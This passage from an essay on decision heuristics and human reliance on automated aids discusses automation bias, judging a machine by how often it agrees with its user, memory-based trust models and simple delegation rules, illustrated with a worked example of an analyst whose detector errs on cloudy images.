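A second criticism is that ordinary regression is too weak a benchmark. Gigerenzer and colleagues themselves report that a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on each other, predicted up to three points better than take-the-best on the 20 data sets. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) answer that take-the-best nearly always beats sophisticated methods at comparing cities when the learning sample is small.

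Accounts differ on how well fast-and-frugal trees perform. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* cites medical studies in which trees were more accurate than complex models, especially after learning from small samples. Luan and colleagues describe a comparison on 30 tasks in which trees did only "nearly as well" on small samples, though their results were the most stable.

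Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) showed mathematically that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of a Bayesian form of regression with very strong prior assumptions. In their simulations, versions between the heuristics and ordinary regression predicted best. These give weak evidence less weight but don't discard it. On this account, ordinary regression does worse because it fits small samples too closely, and a statistician can correct that without ignoring any cues. I find this persuasive for someone who has a computer and a data set. A doctor at a bedside doesn't have the time or means to do this, so a rule that comes close with two or three cues may still be the best one available to her.

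The third criticism is that the theory must explain how people choose a heuristic. If the mind has a toolbox of rules, researchers can explain almost any behaviour after the fact by picking a rule that matches it. Wang and colleagues reply that people learn from experience which rules succeed, as the participants in the creditworthiness experiment did, but they concede that research has not gone much further. Learning this way requires people to find out when they were wrong. Wang and colleagues also note that several rules often do about equally well, in which case a poor choice makes little difference.

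### When intuition deserves confidence

Kahneman later examined that requirement with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how experienced firefighters recognise what to do without comparing options. Although they had expected to disagree, they concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that a person's intuition deserves confidence when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters can't, however experienced they are, because the available cues predict too little.

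Kahneman and Klein also warn that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is sound. They repeat Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself, and each new case gave him another reason to trust his judgement.

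## Simple rules for deciding when to rely on a machine

People can be as confident in a bad shortcut as in a good one, so which shortcuts they use to judge machines is a separate question from which ones they should use.

Most researchers who study these shortcuts draw on Kahneman and Tversky, social psychology or theories of memory more than on Gigerenzer, so comparisons between their findings and his fast-and-frugal heuristics are usually inferences. Walsh and Feigh, however, looked for Gigerenzer's rules in people's behaviour. Their task, though, involved choosing places on a map rather than judging a machine. Only 3% of the strategies they identified were take-the-best, his best-known rule, and none gave every cue equal weight. About three-quarters used just two or three kinds of information, so people were frugal even though they seldom used take-the-best.

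### Following the machine as a shortcut

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka call it automation bias when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

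*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and the students using it followed an average of 3.92 of them.

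The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%. Too much trust is therefore a poor explanation for this behavior. Students who felt that the aid took responsibility off their hands made more errors of both kinds.

The shortcut also had benefits, since students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. In Gigerenzer's terms (the comparison is an inference), relying on the aid suited an environment where it was nearly always right. The students could have done even better by glancing at the gauges after each announcement.

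Some of these errors may come from lapses of attention rather than a judgement about the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes automation bias partly to attention, and reports that it affects experts as well as novices. A student who is busy with the joystick may miss a silent gauge without having decided to rely on the aid.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 more recent studies. In one of these, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists an AI's assessments of mammograms. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

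In other studies in the review, people seem to have followed the machine selectively, when it gave them a reason to do what they were already inclined to do. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to decide whether to end teachers' contracts, with advice from an algorithm. Participants were more willing to act on low scores when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Two further studies found no automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

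### Sorting machines into good and bad

In Walsh and Feigh's experiment, the people who sorted an AI's performance into separate levels judged it most accurately when it had met all of its criteria or none. They were least accurate at judging whether it had avoided no-go areas, the criterion with the least weight, and they seldom clicked to check it. Walsh and Feigh suggest that people may leave out the least important criterion. They did not measure reliance, so their warning about over-reliance is untested.

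Rating a machine as simply good or bad can be enough for deciding whether to rely on it, but the results depend on whether a person rates the machine as a whole or separately for each kind of case. If the analyst rates the whole detector as bad, she ignores it and gets her usual 80 images right out of 100. If she rates it as good on clear images and bad on cloudy ones, she gets 85 right, as many as someone who knows its exact accuracy on both.

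### Judging a machine by how often it agrees

When the result of a decision comes late or never, people have to judge a machine by something other than its track record. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge it by how often it agrees with them. In the first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each case, they answered, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were right.

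People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and had mostly given the same answer to each. That majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. Lu and Yin created three models that were each right in 14 cases but matched the majority in 8, 14 or all 20. The models then made identical predictions on ten harder cases. On these, workers who had seen more agreement switched to the model's answer more often (p = 0.006), and the trend was the same whether the model was right or wrong. They also thought their model was more accurate.

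They preferred the less useful model. The model that always matched the majority also made the majority's six mistakes, so following it could not correct any of them. The model that matched the majority in only 8 cases was right in all six that the majority got wrong. Someone who always knew when to follow the model would have got 14 cases right with the first model and 20 with the second.

The same trade-off holds whenever a person and a machine choose between two answers. Let *h* be the person's accuracy, *d* the machine's, and *A* the share of cases in which they agree. They are both wrong in (1 + A − h − d)/2 of the cases, and perfect selection between their answers gets all the others right:

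best possible score = (1 + h + d − A) / 2

If their accuracies stay the same, each additional ten points of agreement lowers this ceiling by five points. The table applies the formula to the analyst and her detector, which is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of cloudy ones. One column shows the results if their errors are independent within each kind of image, and the other shows the results if their errors overlap as much as possible.

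| | Errors independent | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement on clear images | 74% | 90% |
| Agreement on cloudy images | 56% | 80% |
| Agreement on all images | 65% | 85% |
| Best possible score | 95% | 85% |

An analyst who judges detectors by how often they agree with her would prefer the one in the right-hand column, which can add less to her own work. The difference matters only if she can tell whether she or the detector is right when they disagree. If clouds are her only clue to that, she gets 85 in both columns.

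Agreement can still be a good cue. If the errors are independent, then:

A = hd + (1 − h)(1 − d)

The analyst knows that she is right 80% of the time, so she can work out from 74% agreement that the detector is right on 90% of clear images, and from 56% agreement that it is right on 60% of cloudy ones. She would learn when to follow it without checking any true answers. But if their errors overlap, the same calculation could lead her to conclude wrongly, from 80% agreement on cloudy images, that the detector is always right on them. Lu and Yin cite research on human advisers with a similar conclusion, that agreement is a reliable guide when two people judge independently but misleads them when they share a bias.

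In a second experiment, with 466 workers, Lu and Yin told the workers after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. The workers' reliance then depended on this figure, and their agreement with the model no longer made a clear difference. Even one overall accuracy figure can thus replace the shortcut of judging a model by agreement, although people can't use it to identify which cases to doubt.

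Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found a much weaker effect. Their 493 participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and the algorithm agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. More agreement had little effect on how much they later relied on the algorithm. It made them more confident in their own predictions, but only if they had not learned the outcomes.

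These results are compatible with Lu and Yin's. A person who is unsure of her own answer has little reason to trust a machine more because it agrees with her, and Lu and Yin chose cases on which people felt sure. Fogliato and colleagues also told all participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them another reason to trust it. The added confidence is worrying because agreement on cases where people do little better than guess is poor evidence that they are right.

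Experts also use agreement between machines to decide when to rely on them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed nine teams of experienced quiz players (23 people) who competed with the help of AI agents. On "bonus" questions, each team settled on an answer, saw the answers of two agents, and then gave its final answer. When teams revised their answers, the most common reason was that the agents agreed with each other (55% of decisions), followed by the players' own knowledge (35%). The agents' stated confidence accounted for only 2%.

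Teams missed a right answer from an agent 3.9% of the time, but 64.5% of the time when the other agent had repeated the team's own wrong answer. They gave up a right answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both agents gave the same wrong answer. Gor and colleagues also report that revisions based on the agents' agreement were right every time, which is hard to reconcile with the higher rate. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may differ with newer models.

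### Cues and remembered cases

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, offer a general account of how people form such judgements. They separate a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, from the trustworthiness that a person perceives. She gets from one to the other through cues, much as she might infer from colourful clothes and a lot of talking that a stranger is extraverted. Whether she ends up right depends on four conditions, which the analyst's use of clouds can illustrate:

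- Relevance: the detector really does make more errors on cloudy images.
- Availability: she can see the clouds, which she could not do if the software showed her only a list of labels.
- Detection: she notices them.
- Utilisation: she draws the right conclusion, and doesn't take clouds as a sign that she needs the detector more.

Judgements also spread from person to person in this model. If an inspector certifies the detector, the certificate becomes a cue for the analyst, who may never learn what the inspector tested. The model is theoretical, and Schlicker and colleagues report no new experiment. They build it on the work of the psychologists Egon Brunswik and David Funder. It resembles take-the-best, which also starts from fallible cues, but that comparison is an inference.

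The quiz tournament is an example of poor utilisation. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of the agents' explanations. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an answer was right. Players tended instead to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors both of correctness and of the players' choices.

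Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, explain trust by memory instead. In their computer model, a person stores each experience with a machine as a set of three things: the cues she saw, the choice she made, and the outcome. Faced with a new case, she expects a blend of the outcomes she remembers. A memory counts for more if it is recent, if she has met it often, and if it resembles the present case. The first two influences enter through its activation:

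activation = log(Σⱼ tⱼ⁻ᵈ) + noise

The formula has one term for each occasion when she had or recalled the experience. In each term, *t* is the time since that occasion, and *d* sets how fast memories fade. The model then adds a bonus for similarity.

Suppose the detector was wrong one image ago and right four and nine images ago, and the three images are equally similar to the present one. If *d* is 0.5 and each memory counts in proportion to t⁻ᵈ, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The analyst then puts the probability that the detector is right at (1/2 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 45%, although it was right two times out of three. Similarity can give her trust some resolution, since on a cloudy image she will mostly recall other cloudy images.

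Lebiere and colleagues based the model on people who searched aerial images for a target. For each image, they could ask an automated assistant or a human commander. The assistant answered at once and pointed the right way 70% of the time, while the commander was always right but took five seconds. The model reproduced their choices fairly well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to their own ratings.

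The two accounts overlap, because the remembered experiences contain cues, but they suit different situations. An analyst can judge a new detector by its certificate before she has any memories of it, but after a year's work her memories are likely to matter more. Romeo and Conti describe a 2022 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who met a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who met its weaknesses first. Neither account obviously explains this result, and if old memories simply faded, first impressions should not last so well.

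The players' decisions to delegate fit the memory account better. On "tossup" questions, an agent could buzz in and answer without asking its team. A wrong answer could lose the team five points, and it shut the whole team out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. The agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether the team muted it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more often on subjects where agents did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning.

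Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and they gained 79% of the points they would have gained with perfect foresight. But they muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, by almost ten questions on average. Anyone who judges an agent by its recent accuracy will inevitably mute it somewhat late, because they can respond to its mistakes only after it makes them.

### How far one cue can take the analyst

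The analyst's rule, "follow the detector on clear images only", is effectively a fast-and-frugal tree with one question. Applying Gigerenzer's idea to reliance on a machine is an inference. She gets her 85 images right without knowing why clouds confuse the detector, how engineers trained it, or exactly how accurate it is on clear or cloudy images.

The rule assumes that the detector is more accurate than she is on clear images. If *d* is its accuracy on those images, the rule gets 50d + 40 images right, which beats ignoring the detector only if *d* is above 80%. When an update cuts *d* to 55%, her score falls to 67.5, below the 80 she would get alone.

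A second rule can guard against this. After each update, she checks the detector's answers for 20 clear images against the true ones and stops following it if five or more are wrong. If the detector is still right 90% of the time, she has about a 4% chance of stopping wrongly. If its accuracy has fallen to 55%, she has only a 2% chance of failing to stop. She is more likely to miss a smaller decline. If accuracy has fallen to 75%, she has about a 41% chance of continuing to follow the detector, but that mistake does much less harm because she would get 2.5 more images wrong in every 100 than if she worked alone.

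A designer can simplify a machine's display in the same way. In another experiment, Walsh and Feigh tested a decision aid that cut the kinds of information on a map from six to three. They report that such an aid can speed up decisions without making them worse. The designer must know which three kinds to keep, just as the analyst must know that clouds matter.

### Teaching people rules

Telling people to check everything doesn't work very well. In a second flight experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. The rest also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, and only the last group did reliably better than the others. Neither showing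 the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference. No form of training reduced omission errors, which fits the view that these errors depend more on attention.

A busy person will probably stop following the rule "always check" because it demands the same effort on every case. A rule for deciding when to defer has to identify the cases that need that effort. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) presents a way to write such rules automatically. An algorithm searches past cases for groups where people should rely on the AI more or less than they otherwise would. A language model describes each group in words, and people study the descriptions before they start work. In experiments on object detection and question answering, the researchers found that this can make teams more accurate.

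In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai and colleagues (2022) had people write the rules themselves. Participants specified the kinds of online comment on which they would trust a moderation model to act alone, and the researchers report promising results. This approach suits a moderator who has a million comments and can't look at each one. But nobody looks at the comments the model handles alone, so a moderator who writes bad rules gets no warning.

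The quiz teams of 2026 had less precise control, because a mute lasted for the rest of the game, whatever the questions were about. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that users can set by topic and difficulty. Muted agents still offered suggestions on bonus questions, so a team could stop an agent from answering rashly without losing its help on those questions.

### Can a rule be the shared model?

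Jonker and colleagues count a model as shared when teammates' models give the same answers to the same questions. A short explicit rule can meet that standard more easily than a full picture of the machine can. An engineer can't write a rule about clouds into the detector itself, but could add a program that measures cloud cover and sends every image with more than 30% cloud to the analyst without a label. The analyst and the program would then give the same answer about who decides a given image.

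The team can also check whether the program and the analyst each follow the rule. The analyst can search the log for cloudy images that she never received, and the program can alert her supervisor when she overrules the detector on clear images. Neither check requires measuring what she believes about the detector, which researchers find hard to do.

But the rule covers only the division of work, so it won't help her understand why the detector begins to fail in some new way, such as on snow. She and the program may also disagree about which images are clear. If she counts thin haze as cloud and the program doesn't, she will assume that hazy images are coming to her while the detector's labels for them go through unchecked. An exact threshold solves this only if she knows what 30% cloud looks like.

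Sharing the rule does not make it correct. After the harmful update, the analyst and the program would still agree about who decides each image, but both would be wrong to leave the clear ones to the detector. The check on 20 clear images calibrates trust because it compares the rule with the facts. None of these experiments tested a rule that both partners hold, so the rule's value as a shared model is an inference.

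### Stable and unstable worlds

In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, such as chess, and that human judgement and simple rules work better under uncertainty. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches and failed to predict the 2009 swine flu. He and his colleagues found that a rule using only the latest available figure for flu-related doctor visits made better predictions.

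The re-arrest experiment supports half of this view. Fogliato and colleagues had data on 117,464 defendants, yet their two algorithms were right only 66% of the time. Always predicting "no re-arrest" would have been right about 60% of the time, since about 40% of the defendants were re-arrested, so the large dataset added little accuracy. But human judgement did no better on the hard cases. The two algorithms gave opposite predictions on these, so they were right 50% of the time on average, while the participants were right 45% of the time. The participants were online workers and the algorithms were fairly simple, and judges with more information might do better.

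Newer systems also cope with more novelty than the example of chess suggests. The quiz questions were designed to exploit the known weaknesses of both people and AI. Experienced players were right on 43% of the bonus questions before they saw any help, while an agent picked at random was right on 59%. This is consistent with Gigerenzer's view, because the answers to quiz questions are stable even if the wording is new, but it suggests that a world can be stable enough for an algorithm without looking familiar. The players still contributed, since their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 78% if they had always picked the better of their two agents' answers.

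A harder test would be a task in which the facts change, as they do for the analyst when someone updates the detector or an enemy adopts new camouflage. Her simple rule is easy to learn from a few cases, but it fails completely if a change reverses its one cue. A statistical formula fitted to the old detector's errors would fail on the same images, and she would find it harder to see which part had gone wrong.
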